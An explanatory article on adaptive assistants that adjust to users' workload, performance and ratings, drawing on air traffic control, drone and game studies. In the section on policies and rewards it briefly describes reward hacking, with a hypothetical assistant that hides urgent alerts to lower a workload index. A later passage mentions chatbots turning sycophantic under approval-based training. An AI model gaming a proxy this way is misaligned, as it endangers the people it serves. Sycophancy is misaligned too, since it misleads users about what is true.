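# AI Assistants That Adapt to Their Users' Performance and Ratings

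## What is a feedback loop between a person and an AI assistant?

In a feedback loop between a person and an AI assistant, the assistant receives data about the effects of its help, and that data changes the help it gives later. Engineers call this a closed loop. For example, a spelling checker has a very small feedback loop if it stops flagging a surname after its owner has dismissed the warning a few times, but has none if it underlines the same words for everybody. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have designed such loops since at least the 1980s for pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators (people who do a task with a machine's help). Chatbots and writing assistants have since brought the idea into office and consumer software, where operators are called users.

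An air traffic controller, for example, is responsible for one block of airspace. The radar screen shows every aircraft in it and a stream of alerts, a few urgent and most minor. An assistant can hide the minor ones. At ten o'clock the controller has six aircraft and sees every alert. Half an hour later there are eighteen aircraft, two pilots are calling at once, and a reminder about a routine code change covers part of the screen.

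The loop has five steps. First, the assistant measures things such as the number of aircraft, how long the air traffic controller takes to answer a call, perhaps heart rate or brain activity, and perhaps a quick rating on request. Any measurement or rating that the assistant uses to adapt is a signal. Second, it uses the signals to estimate the operator's state, meaning the person's current condition as it bears on the task. The most important state here is workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that the task takes up, though fatigue and trust in the assistant also matter. No sensor measures these directly, so the estimate is always an inference and can be wrong. Third, the assistant chooses how to help, for example by showing or hiding minor alerts. Fourth, it observes the result, such as whether the controller answers faster or misses something. Fifth, it updates, either by restoring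 the alerts when the rush is over or by changing the rule it will apply next time.

Something very close to this already exists in a simulator. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, fitted twelve student controllers in Toulouse with scalp electrodes that recorded electrical brain activity (EEG). Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. Software picked out the features of the brain rhythms that best told the two apart and gave each feature a weight. During the test it then computed, eight times a second,

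y(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + b

where each f is the strength of one rhythm at one place on the scalp, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The average of y over the last 30 seconds was the workload index. When the index rose above the student's own threshold, the screen showed only critical alarms, dropped aircraft that would not enter the sector, and made collision warnings and calling aircraft stand out. Below the threshold these changes switched off. Controllers and human factors experts helped to choose the 30 seconds, as a compromise between an index that follows workload closely and a display that does not keep switching. In calibration the method told easy traffic from hard with a mean accuracy of 75%, which is useful but a long way from certain.

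Hiding alerts should lower workload, and the next reading of the index shows whether it has, which closes the loop. This also makes the loop hard to tune. When hiding alerts works, the index falls, so the assistant shows the alerts again, workload rises, and the assistant hides them again. Thermostats have the same problem, and designers of assistants use the same solution. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, specify one threshold for increasing help and another for reducing it, and require the condition to last for a minimum time before anything changes.

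An assistant can adjust more than alerts. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) sorts the possible adjustments into four groups: who does a task, when it happens, how the person and the machine exchange information, and what information the person gets. Hiding minor alerts belongs to the last group. The paper gives the example of a pilot landing with an engine on fire, whom the system should interrupt only for the most essential alerts. It also describes a system that misreads the situation and offers the pilot weather updates instead of nearby landing sites.

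Air traffic controllers already use many support tools, but as of January 2026 no system in operation automated their decisions, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Assistants that respond to the controller's mental state are at an early stage. The European research project CODA, for which Veyrié and colleagues wrote their specification, tested its prototype with four controllers in a simulation in March 2025 (Bonelli, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, 2025).

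### Who changes the help

Help is fixed when a designer decides once, for every controller and every hour of the day, whether to show minor alerts. It is adaptable when the controller can hide those alerts with a button, and adaptive when the system hides them automatically.

*Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?* describes a driving experiment that compared two fixed levels of steering sensitivity with a car whose driver switched between them by pressing a button and a car that switched by itself. The self-switching car changed settings according to its location on the road, regardless of how the driver was doing. It was adaptive but not a closed loop in the sense used here, because the driver's response did not affect the next switch.

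The case for letting the machine make the change goes back to 1988, when the engineer William Rouse set out the idea of adaptive aiding. *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems* (Andes and Rouse, 1992) describes the usual approach at the time as computerizing whatever could be computerized and making the remaining tasks as easy as possible for the human. Most of the resulting systems were either never deployed or deployed but not used. Rouse proposed that a machine should help "only at those points in time when human performance needs support" (quoted in *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*).

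*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) reproduces the criteria Rouse attached to the proposal. The level of aiding should rise when the task's demands would otherwise push human performance below an acceptable level. Dealing with the aid should also take less effort as demands rise. The aid will quite likely have to start the change itself, because a person who needs it, such as a controller handling eighteen aircraft, has no attention to spare and may never press the button.

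A good deal of experience with automation that changes unasked counts against this. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that people who change the level of automation themselves can anticipate and prepare for the change, which can increase trust, situational awareness and acceptance. The report cites a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun in which studies generally favoured automation that users adjust over automation that adjusts itself on workload, performance and preference, though there were few such studies. It also concedes Rouse's point that operators are sometimes too busy to make the change. Comparisons of average workload or preference do not settle that point, because it concerns the busiest few minutes of a shift.

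Most recent designs therefore mix the two. Veyrié and colleagues give their assistant three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it offers to take over a routine task and waits for the controller's approval. In the third, it starts the task, announces that it has done so, and gives the controller a short time to veto it. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart in all three modes. The second mode protects the controller's authority but adds another question to answer, arguably at a bad moment. The third mode is meant for such moments.

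Users of language-model tools ask for a similar mixture. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), most learners who tried an assistant called ChatWise wanted it to adjust its guidance automatically to their expertise and to let them control how it adjusted. One complained that its feedback was too basic for someone with experience. A group of them designed a setting for prior knowledge and added like and dislike buttons so the system could learn which feedback they found useful.

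### The fast loop and the slow loop

The five steps can change either the help itself or the rule that determines it. Restoring the alerts after a rush changes the help but not the rule. Raising the threshold because this controller copes well with eighteen aircraft changes the rule, and therefore every later decision. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, bases its model of the field on this difference.

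Their fast loop has four stages: observe, model the context, estimate uncertainty, and intervene. Simpler accounts leave out the third. An assistant that has watched a controller for two weeks has less information about that person than about a colleague it has worked with for ten years, so it should be less ready to hide things. The slow loop has two stages, evaluating the outcome and adapting. Both loops read from and write to a common store that holds models of each person, records of past episodes and the current version of the rule. The fast loop can treat people differently only by using what the slow loop has stored there, and it records the only data from which the slow loop can learn.

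Moghaddam and Alipour illustrate the model with a hypothetical factory aisle, which nobody has built, where people work alongside delivery robots. Within seconds, a robot gives more room to a technician whose path it cannot predict, explains its next move to an operator in their second week on the job, and stays silent for a veteran. If an operator keeps waving it aside at the handover point, the robot learns over several shifts that the operator wants a different pace. The same gesture can therefore serve both loops, since each wave moves the robot immediately and repeated waves change its later behavior.

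The usual shorthand is that the fast loop runs within a session and the slow loop across sessions. This boundary is a little loose, since Moghaddam and Alipour also place in the slow loop a robot that widens its safety margin around one technician during a shift. A safer test is whether the loop changes the help itself, which makes it fast, or the rule for choosing the help, which makes it slow. The system in Toulouse had only a fast loop, because its weights and threshold did not change after calibration. A chatbot that its maker retrains every few months on the reactions of many users has almost only a slow loop.

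People adapt too. The controller may learn which alerts the assistant tends to hide, and either stop checking for them or start looking for them elsewhere. Researchers call it co-adaptation when both sides change in response to each other. Few of the reviewed works study it.

### Policies, rewards and what they stand for

An assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. A complete policy can be one line written by a person, such as "Hide minor alerts when the workload index exceeds the threshold." Nine of the works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed learn the policy from data, six rely on rules or thresholds, and the rest fix a single kind of intervention in advance. Written rules are easy to inspect, but they fail when conditions change. Learned policies can fit the individual but are harder to predict.

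Reinforcement learning is a common way to learn one. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy so that actions with higher rewards become more likely in similar situations. What it tries to make as large as possible is usually the expected total over time,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount matters for assistants. With a small γ the system favours whatever relieves the controller in the next minute, even if the controller's skills fade over the next year.

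Designers must decide what to reward, but a machine can seldom measure exactly what people want. Airline passengers, for example, want aircraft kept apart. The assistant in Toulouse measured brain rhythms to estimate workload, which in turn stood in for the risk of error. A signal used in this way is called a proxy. If a learning assistant were rewarded whenever the workload index fell, it might score very well by hiding every alert, including urgent ones, even though this could lead to a collision. Raising the reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking. It can happen without ill intent when there is a gap between the proxy and the goal.

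Whether an assistant's help does any good also depends on reliance, meaning how far the person acts on its output. Reliance is appropriate when the person acts on correct output and rejects incorrect output. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) names two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is trusting automation that performs worse than the person does, and disuse is distrusting automation that performs better. Reliance can be hard to see. A controller who trusts the assistant to hide only trivial information is relying on it whenever the screen shows nothing new. Moghaddam and Alipour make a similar observation about a factory worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches. The worker may be sensibly used to the robot or may be complacent, and an observer can't tell which until the robot does something unusual.

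The most demanding standard for the pair is complementary performance, which means that the person and AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose a controller alone spots 90 of 100 developing conflicts, the software alone spots 94, and the two together spot 92. The assistant has helped the controller, but the pair still does worse than the software alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A feedback loop can therefore work as designed and improve the pair's performance from month to month without meeting this standard.

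### Whose feedback it is

Much of the human feedback used to train today's language models comes from people the model is not helping. Developers pay annotators to compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, then train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. An annotator asked about the alerts would look at two pictures of a busy radar screen, pick one according to written guidelines and go on to the next pair. A poor choice would have no consequences for the annotator, but the controller would have to work the sector with it.

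The controller therefore knows things the annotator cannot, such as which alerts were a nuisance that morning, whether the quiet screen helped, and what happened ten minutes later. The assistant can learn some of this without asking. When a controller brings back a hidden alert, that suggests the assistant should not have hidden it. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback, and in office software it consists of accepting, editing or undoing what the assistant has done. The alternative is to ask users directly. The students in Toulouse filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire for rating the workload of a task just completed, but only at the end of each scenario, and their answers played no part in switching the display.

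People who live with an assistant's results are not necessarily reliable judges of them. An annotator has time to check facts and no stake in a pleasant answer, but a tired controller may like an empty screen simply because it is empty. Ratings sometimes rise while measured performance falls, or the reverse, which researchers call dissociation. A chatbot trained on its users' approval can become sycophantic, telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. The controller also sees only the alerts that the assistant leaves on the screen, so a missing warning gets no rating unless its absence causes trouble that somebody later traces back to it.

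## What can an assistant measure about how a person is doing?

Without asking any questions, an assistant can measure how well the work is going, how the person performs on a small extra task, what the person does with the assistant's output, and the person's physical state. Questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX add the person's own view, but the person has to either interrupt the work to answer them or answer after the work is over.

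### The work itself

Primary-task results are the speed, errors and outcomes of the job, such as how fast a controller answers a call or how often two aircraft come too close. They are the closest measure an assistant has of what people want from the work, and they are easy to collect where software already logs everything. The assistant can measure response times immediately, but errors are rarer and show up later, and by the time it detects a serious one, it can no longer prevent it.

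Task results can also mislead. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) gave 72 people four tasks at once in a version of NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulation that many workload researchers use. Participants kept a moving target centred, watched gauges, answered radio messages and managed a set of resources. As the load rose from low to high, they got worse at tracking the target and managing resources, but answered the radio more accurately and did slightly better on the gauges. They also responded more slowly to both the gauges and the radio. An assistant that measured only radio accuracy would have wrongly rated people as coping better under a higher load.

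Some jobs produce hardly any results to measure. Christensen, Estepp and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Effects of Day-to-Day Variability of Physiological Data on Operator Functional State* that a person who supervises a highly automated system spends most of the time watching. As the system does more of the work, its records contain less information about the person.

A designer can create data by adding a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. The main job comes first, so slow or missed presses suggest that it leaves little capacity to spare. Each press takes about a second, but the assistant needs several because one slow press means little. The tone also takes up capacity, a burden that Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017), in *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, count against traditional workload measures. This burden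 is heaviest when the person has the least capacity to spare. A busy person may also decide to ignore the tone.

Minor duties already in the job can serve the same purpose without adding work. *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Russell, 2005) describes overloaded operators who drop less demanding tasks to finish the urgent one and do not notice that anything is wrong. A routine code change that a controller has left undone for ten minutes is therefore a warning of overload, although a good controller may have postponed it on purpose.

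Interaction records are even easier to collect, because ordinary use produces them. They include clicks, edits, overrides and how often the person acts on the assistant's suggestions. Moghaddam and Alipour note that such records intrude less on privacy than cameras do and relate directly to the joint work. In office software, they are often the only objective signal.

Acceptance and override rates show what a person did with the assistant's output, but not how the person is doing. Suppose 90 of 100 suggestions are correct and the user accepts 95. The user has accepted at least five wrong ones, but the acceptance rate alone would look like a success. To tell whether reliance is appropriate, the assistant needs data on which suggestions were right, and in much office work nobody finds out until later, if at all. A burst of overrides is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the user is struggling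 or that the assistant is making mistakes.

### Signals from the body

An assistant can measure body signals without any action from the person, even when the work produces no results. The usual signals are EEG, heart rate, breathing, blinks and eye movements. They are useful mainly because, as Zhang, Yin and Wang argue, they can change before performance visibly falls. EEG seems to carry most of the information. When Christensen and colleagues removed the heart and eye measures from their system, its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

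The electrodes produce hundreds of readings a second, but software needs a longer stretch of signal to measure the strength of a rhythm. Zhang, Yin and Wang used ten seconds and Christensen and colleagues used forty, so the estimate always lags a little behind the person's current state.

Laboratory EEG also requires a cap of electrodes, often with gel, and muscle movements and electrical equipment disturb it. Lighter devices can do nearly as well. *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces* (Schroeder, 2025) collected data from 80 people and found that a wearable set with seven sponge electrodes could match a 64-electrode laboratory cap. Cheaper devices have had mixed results. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* (2026) reports that electrodes in the ear distinguished low from high workload with more than 70% accuracy during mental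 arithmetic and finger tapping. *Neural Signatures Within and Between Chess Puzzle Solving and Standard Cognitive Tasks* (2025) used a consumer headband, whose readings gave a modest score on a memory task and were no better than chance on mental rotation or the Stroop task, in which people must ignore a distracting word.

Sale and colleagues used only a webcam and software that tracked points on the face to compute how far and how fast the head, pupils, eyelids and mouth moved. Under high load, people narrowed their eyes, moved their gaze faster and opened their mouths more. Some of these movements had little to do with mental effort. People opened their mouths because the radio task required them to speak, and they probably looked down to use the keyboard. A system that learns such movements may be measuring how much a person is talking and typing. A camera that films an employee's face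 all day also records much more than workload, which is one reason to limit the monitoring of workers.

### How to build a workload classifier

Researchers estimate workload from body signals by training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories such as "easy" and "hard". One example is the system Christensen and colleagues built for the US Air Force.

The first step is calibration. Eight people practised the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for about three hours, until they stopped improving, so that later changes in their signals would not simply reflect learning. They then worked through five-minute periods of low, medium and high difficulty, three times a day on five days spread over a month. The difficulty setting served as the label for each stretch of data. This is convenient, but if a person gives up halfway through a hard period, the data from the rest of it are still labelled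 "hard".

Next, software turns the recordings into features, meaning numbers that summarize a stretch of signal. Nine measures from each of 21 brain and eye channels, most of them the strength of one frequency band, gave 189 features. The time between heartbeats and the rate, size and duration of blinks brought the total to 193. The software computed all of them over a 40-second window, then moved the window forward by five seconds and computed them again. It also put the features on a common scale,

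z = (x − m) / s

where x is the raw value, m is the average for that feature and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. Without this step a feature with large numbers could swamp the others.

The third step is training. The Toulouse system used a single weighted sum of features. Christensen and colleagues tried three methods, and the most accurate was a neural network, which combines many such sums. Each unit in the network computes one sum, a, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a function such as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Further units combine these values to classify a window as easy or hard. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on half of the labelled windows. The program keeps a change in the weights only if errors do not rise on a separate quarter of the windows, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

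In 2003, Wilson and Russell, working for the Air Force, published an early test of a neural network that classified people's workload in real time. It used 43 features from six EEG channels and from the eyes, heart and breathing of seven people as they worked. It was right 85% of the time at baseline, 82% on the easy version of the task and 86% on the hard one. In another paper that year, *Operator Functional State Classification Using Multiple Psychophysiological Features in Air Traffic Control*, they sorted the signals of seven air traffic controllers into four levels of workload with 84 to 88% accuracy. With only two levels, acceptable and excessive, accuracy rose to 98%.

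A classifier's measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose the test data. Two 40-second windows that start five seconds apart share 35 seconds of data. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the classifier has already been trained on most of the test window. Christensen and colleagues reached 99% accuracy when training and test windows came from the same day, and they acknowledge that the overlap may have raised their accuracy over the shortest intervals. An assistant in use has a harder task, because every window it classifies comes after its training has ended.

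### New people, new days and new tasks

A useful classifier has to work on days after it was trained. When Christensen and colleagues tested theirs on a day not included in its training data, accuracy fell from 99% to at most 83%, and reaching 83% took four days of training data. Most of the loss occurred within hours, and accuracy was not significantly worse after a gap of two weeks than after a gap of one day.

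This is partly because the signals themselves change from day to day. During hard work, one person's feature might be slightly higher on Monday and slightly lower on Tuesday. A classifier trained only on Monday's data would then treat Tuesday's lower values as a sign of easy work. Training on several days helps because it favours features that shift in the same direction each day. Recalibrating with two and a half minutes of new data at each difficulty level also improved accuracy minutes later and probably hours later, but the benefit did not last to the next day.

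More recent methods still have this problem. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared several networks that detect from EEG whether a passenger perceives danger. All did worse on a session recorded on another day. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the accuracies for each category, so common categories don't count more than rare ones.

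Workload is harder to estimate for a new person than for a familiar person on a new day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGIB-Workload*, used electrodes to record eight air traffic controllers at five levels of load, from rest to handling an emergency. Their model identified the level correctly 82% of the time for controllers whose earlier data it had trained on, but only 29% of the time for controllers it had never seen, compared with 20% for guessing. The twelve other methods tested did worse. Eight people are very few to learn from, and the same model reached 81% on new people when it had data from 48 people and only had to distinguish rest from multitasking. That result is less useful to an assistant, which could probably notice that somebody is resting without electrodes. The paper also gives a biological explanation, citing earlier work in which one person's patterns of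 brain connectivity on two different tasks were often more alike than two people's patterns on the same task.

The webcam was also less accurate for new people. Sale and colleagues' webcam classifier picked the right one of three load levels 85% of the time when it had data from everyone, but only 43% of the time for a new person, where guessing would give 33%. The 85% is probably too high, because neighbouring windows again overlapped. A classifier that used only speed and accuracy on the tasks was right 55% of the time with data from everyone and 51% for a new person, so it was less accurate than the webcam for familiar people but more accurate for new ones.

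A personal webcam model takes time to become accurate. With two minutes of data at each load level, it was right about half the time, and with eleven windows per level it reached 73% and was still improving. Even then, accuracy ranged from 23% for one participant to 98% for another, so a designer who quotes the average to new customers is promising accuracy that many of them won't get.

The calibration data must also resemble the real work. Models trained only on Sale and colleagues' two-minute warm-up periods scored 37% in the main session, barely above chance, although the tasks were the same. Short recalibration did work in the Air Force study, perhaps because Christensen and colleagues added a few minutes of new data to a full day of earlier data, and the new data came from the same kind of five-minute trial they were testing.

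Transfer to new tasks has had less direct testing, but there are reasons to expect it to be poor. *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025) reached 91% accuracy between two levels of load and found that differences in brain activity depended more on the task than on the user's profile. A classifier can therefore seem to measure workload when it has learned to recognize the task. The in-ear system still reached 70% when trained on arithmetic and finger tapping together, so one model can cover both tasks, but this doesn't show that it would work on a third. *REVELIO* (2025) describes a stricter test. Researchers train a model on the easiest and hardest versions of a memory task or video game, then test it on the middle version with people whose data it has never seen. If the model has learned something like a scale of load, its output should fall between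 those for the easiest and hardest versions.

Measurement is harder in realistic work. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) found in their systematic review, *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, that the best models were significantly less accurate when people had several tasks at once, at least in studies that defined workload by the amount of work assigned. Schroeder found 80 to 90% accuracy for extreme differences in workload but only about 60% for subtle ones, such as low against medium effort, regardless of the equipment. An assistant usually needs to detect the subtle differences, because it should act before they become extreme.

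### Separating the person from the assistant

Even perfect measurements would only show how a person performs with the assistant's help. In Russell's simulated combat missions, operators missed the weapon release point in 25% of trials without adaptive help and in 8% of trials with it. An assistant with records of only the aided trials would underestimate how often its operators miss without help.

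Some arithmetic shows how much this can hide. Let the assistant handle a share h of the alerts and get a proportion q of them right, while the controller handles the rest and gets a proportion p right. The success rate of the pair is then

hq + (1 − h)p

If the assistant handles 80% of the alerts with 95% accuracy and the controller gets 80% of the others right, the pair scores 92%. If the controller's accuracy then falls to 60%, the pair still scores 88%. A software update that raises the assistant's accuracy to 99% would bring the pair back above 91%, and a manager would see almost no change in the monthly figures. The controller would still be performing much worse than before, and this will show when the software fails.

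In this example, a log of who handled which alert is enough to separate the assistant's contribution from the controller's. But p describes only the alerts that reach the controller, so if the assistant hands over the hardest ones, p will understate the controller's skill. When both work on the same item, a log can't separate their contributions, because a user who accepts a correct suggestion may have known the answer already or may have clicked without reading.

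Adaptive help switches on when the work is hard, so the minutes with help contain the heaviest traffic and, quite possibly, the most mistakes. Simply comparing minutes with and without help could therefore make a good assistant look harmful. The cleanest remedy is to withhold help at random moments and see what the person does alone. This may take a few extra minutes in an office, but it would be hard to defend in live airspace, so the trial has to move to a simulator, which only imitates real traffic. Another option is to ask for the person's answer before showing the assistant's, which gives an unaided measurement every time but slows the work down.

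Body signals avoid part of this problem because they come from the person alone. But the assistant's help changes what is on the screen, which changes where the person looks and what they type or say. A classifier calibrated on unaided work is then applied to a somewhat different task, which brings the usual difficulties of transfer.

### Good results can hide overload

People can compensate for rising demands by trying harder. Nothing goes wrong whether a job takes up 60% or 95% of a controller's capacity, but at 95% one more call may be too many. An assistant that waits for results to worsen will therefore offer help only once the controller has no spare capacity left. The way people compensate can also hide the overload, as when Russell's operators kept the urgent task going by letting others slip.

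An assistant can measure how close a person comes to failing. Zhang, Yin and Wang had seven trained students control the air in a simulated spacecraft cabin while varying numbers of the automatic controls for oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature failed. Each reading had a target range, an error range and a transition zone between them. Every ten seconds the researchers scored how long the readings had stayed out of the error range, and separately how long they had stayed out of the transition zone. A very low score for avoiding the error range meant that the student's performance had broken down, while a low score for avoiding the transition zone meant that the student was vulnerable, even if no reading had yet gone badly wrong. In air traffic control, an assistant could similarly measure the distance between aircraft, which can shrink well before it falls below the required minimum.

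Slower responses can give a similar warning, as they did on the radio task. Body signals may give one even when the results show no change, but they also raise false alarms. Christensen and colleagues argue that 83% accuracy is good enough if person and machine then do better under overload than they would without monitoring, and they point to a 2007 experiment in which help triggered by body signals improved performance by about half. Whether that holds in ordinary work depends heavily on how rare overload is. Suppose a controller is overloaded 5% of the time, and a classifier that checks every five seconds is right 83% of the time in either state. It makes 720 checks an hour, 36 of them during overload. It catches about 30 of those and raises about 116 false alarms. That may be tolerable if the assistant responds by making urgent warnings brighter, but if it responds by hiding alerts, then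 four times out of five it takes information away from someone who had the capacity to use it.

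## When do people's ratings disagree with their performance?

Asking people how they are doing needs no electrodes, costs almost nothing and works in any job. The answers are usually informative, since people generally describe the tasks they do worse as harder, as Yeh and Wickens (1984) note in *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, a report for NASA. But there are exceptions, and some result from changes a designer would make on purpose, such as adding a helpful display.

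### What a rating asks

Workload ratings measure how much a task demanded of the person. Trust ratings measure whether the person believes the machine will do its job, satisfaction ratings measure whether they found its help useful or pleasant, and preference ratings measure which of two versions they would choose. These ratings can easily differ. For example, a controller may trust an assistant completely but prefer to work without it because the job has become dull. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer doesn't specify which of these users should rate, although companies may use the clicks as a reward in training.

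The NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, splits workload into six parts: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. In the standard version, people rate each part from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs and pick the part that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a part is its weight, w, and the overall score is

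(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where each r is a rating. Suppose a controller rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 20 (where 0 is perfect) and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0. The score is 63. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here gives 47. An assistant that offers help above a score of 55 would therefore help this controller under one version of the questionnaire and not under the other.

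The performance item also makes the workload score depend on what people notice. A controller who misses a warning without realizing it will report good performance, which lowers the score.

When people are asked also affects how well their ratings match their performance. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, had people look up answers online and on paper, with and without links between related items. People rated their confidence during the task, and rated speed, accuracy and usability at the end. An ordinary online search took 107 seconds on average and an indexed paper document took 105, but afterwards people gave the online search 6.9 for speed and the paper 4.3. They seem to have rated what they expected of screens and paper. Cross-referenced paper was the slowest, at 121 seconds, and people were least confident while using it,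 yet at the end they rated it slightly above the indexed paper on all three measures. Their confidence during the task followed their results more closely, so a quick question during work can be more accurate than a long questionnaire after it, though it interrupts the work.

An average rating also depends on who answers. Suppose 60 users of a writing assistant would give it 4 out of 5 and another 40 would give it 2, for an average of 3.2. If half the dissatisfied users stop using it, the average in the next survey rises to 3.5, although nobody has changed their mind and the assistant is no better. People who answer voluntary surveys may also differ from those who ignore them, and a bigger survey doesn't remove that difference.

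### Why a task can go better and feel harder

Yeh and Wickens explain dissociation with a model in which people have several separate mental capacities. Seeing uses a different capacity from hearing, words from spatial layouts, speech from hand movements, and perceiving and thinking from responding. Two tasks interfere much more if they need the same capacity than if they need different ones. For example, a controller can watch the radar more easily while listening to a pilot than while reading a message.

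Performance depends on all of these capacities and on how tasks compete for them. A workload rating is a single number, and people can report only what passes through working memory, which holds the few things they are thinking about at the moment. Well-practised steps barely involve it. The rating is therefore closer to a rough total of conscious effort, and it hardly reflects whether two tasks compete for the same capacity.

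From this, Yeh and Wickens predicted how different changes to a task would affect performance and felt workload. Their numbers are rough and are meaningful only when compared within a row.

| Change to the task | Loss of performance | Rise in felt workload |
|---|---|---|
| Harder perception or thinking in one task | 2 | 2 |
| Harder responses in one task | 2 | 1 |
| A second task that needs the same capacities | 2 | 2 |
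| A second task that needs different capacities | 1 | 2 |
| A reason to try harder | −1 (a gain) | 1 |

Performance and workload ratings can rise together, most simply when people try harder. The same can happen when two easy tasks replace one hard task. In earlier experiments by Wickens, Derrick and Yeh, people used a control to follow a moving target. They performed better with an easy version plus a second easy task than with one hard version, but they rated the pair as more work, because coordinating two tasks takes thought even when neither needs much. In another comparison, a display that predicted where the cursor was heading improved people's tracking, but their workload ratings were higher than the improvement would suggest because they now had two things to watch.

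Yeh and Wickens then ran three experiments that combined tracking with a memory task. Greater effort again improved performance and raised workload ratings, and ratings were less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks. Adding tasks or display elements also made ratings disagree with performance. Contrary to one prediction, people counted the demands of responding as heavily as those of perceiving and thinking, so the second row of the table is doubtful.

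Most assistants add something to the screen. A panel that predicts conflicts between aircraft may prevent errors but still get poor workload ratings because the air traffic controller has to read it. It is more dangerous when performance falls but ratings barely change. This may happen when a spoken warning is moved onto an already crowded display, because the controller then has to watch both it and the radar.

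Measures can also disagree through insensitivity, in which one changes and the other does not. Hancock and Matthews (2019), in *Workload and Performance*, distinguish this from dissociation and from association, in which performance gets worse as workload rises. They conclude that dissociation and insensitivity are more common than existing theories imply. Yeh and Wickens describe insensitivity in both measures. When the information is too poor, as with a badly garbled radio call, people can try harder without doing any better. When a task already exceeds what working memory can hold, ratings respond less to further demands than performance does. In both cases, an assistant would be wrong to conclude from an unchanged measure that nothing has changed.

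### When the questionnaire shows no difference

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In half the runs, a NASA assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent messages when the score changed, and recommended a response once it reached 50. Workload on the NASA-TLX averaged 21 with the assistant and 22 without it. Ratings of trust and situation awareness (how well pilots felt they understood what was happening) were also very close. Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance either. Yet nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful for such missions.

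The pilots' actions suggest that the assistant helped them, even though this looks like a case of people liking a tool that did nothing for them. With the assistant, all ten responded in both kinds of emergency. Without it, only two responded when a drone's battery was draining too fast, and only five when bad weather closed in. Eight pilots therefore responded to the battery problem only when they had the assistant. If the assistant made no difference, the chance of all eight differing in the same direction would be 1 in 128. The published response times cover only the pilots who responded, so the times for the battery problem without the assistant come from just two people. Because the researchers scripted the risk messages, the experiment can't show how pilots would do with an assistant that raises false alarms.

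The pilots' opinion of the assistant agreed with their actions, and the workload questionnaire was insensitive. Workload was low in every run, and the ratings didn't distinguish the simple emergency from the complex one either. A pilot who never notices a failing battery also has little reason to report a demanding flight. Dulchinos and colleagues are unsure whether the pilots' trust ratings were for the assistant or the whole control station.

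### Which AI partner people choose

Games make it easy to compare people's preferences with their performance, because scores are exact and players can try several partners in an hour. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people and an AI partner catch moving targets for a shared score. Each person played with two of five AI agents and chose between them, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with up to 15. One agent ignored the person completely and often took targets the person was already chasing. With at most 5 targets, this agent produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of the pairings that included it. They chose it in 23% when there were up to 15 targets.

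People could have both a pleasant partner and a good score. Another agent used the same planning method but left alone any target the person had clicked on. Its team scores were close behind the other agent's when targets were scarce and slightly, though not significantly, higher when they were plentiful. People chose it in 65% and 62% of its pairings, respectively. People's ratings of their partners predicted more than 80% of their choices. Scores and other measures of play predicted only 62%, and guessing would get about half right. Players also preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it.

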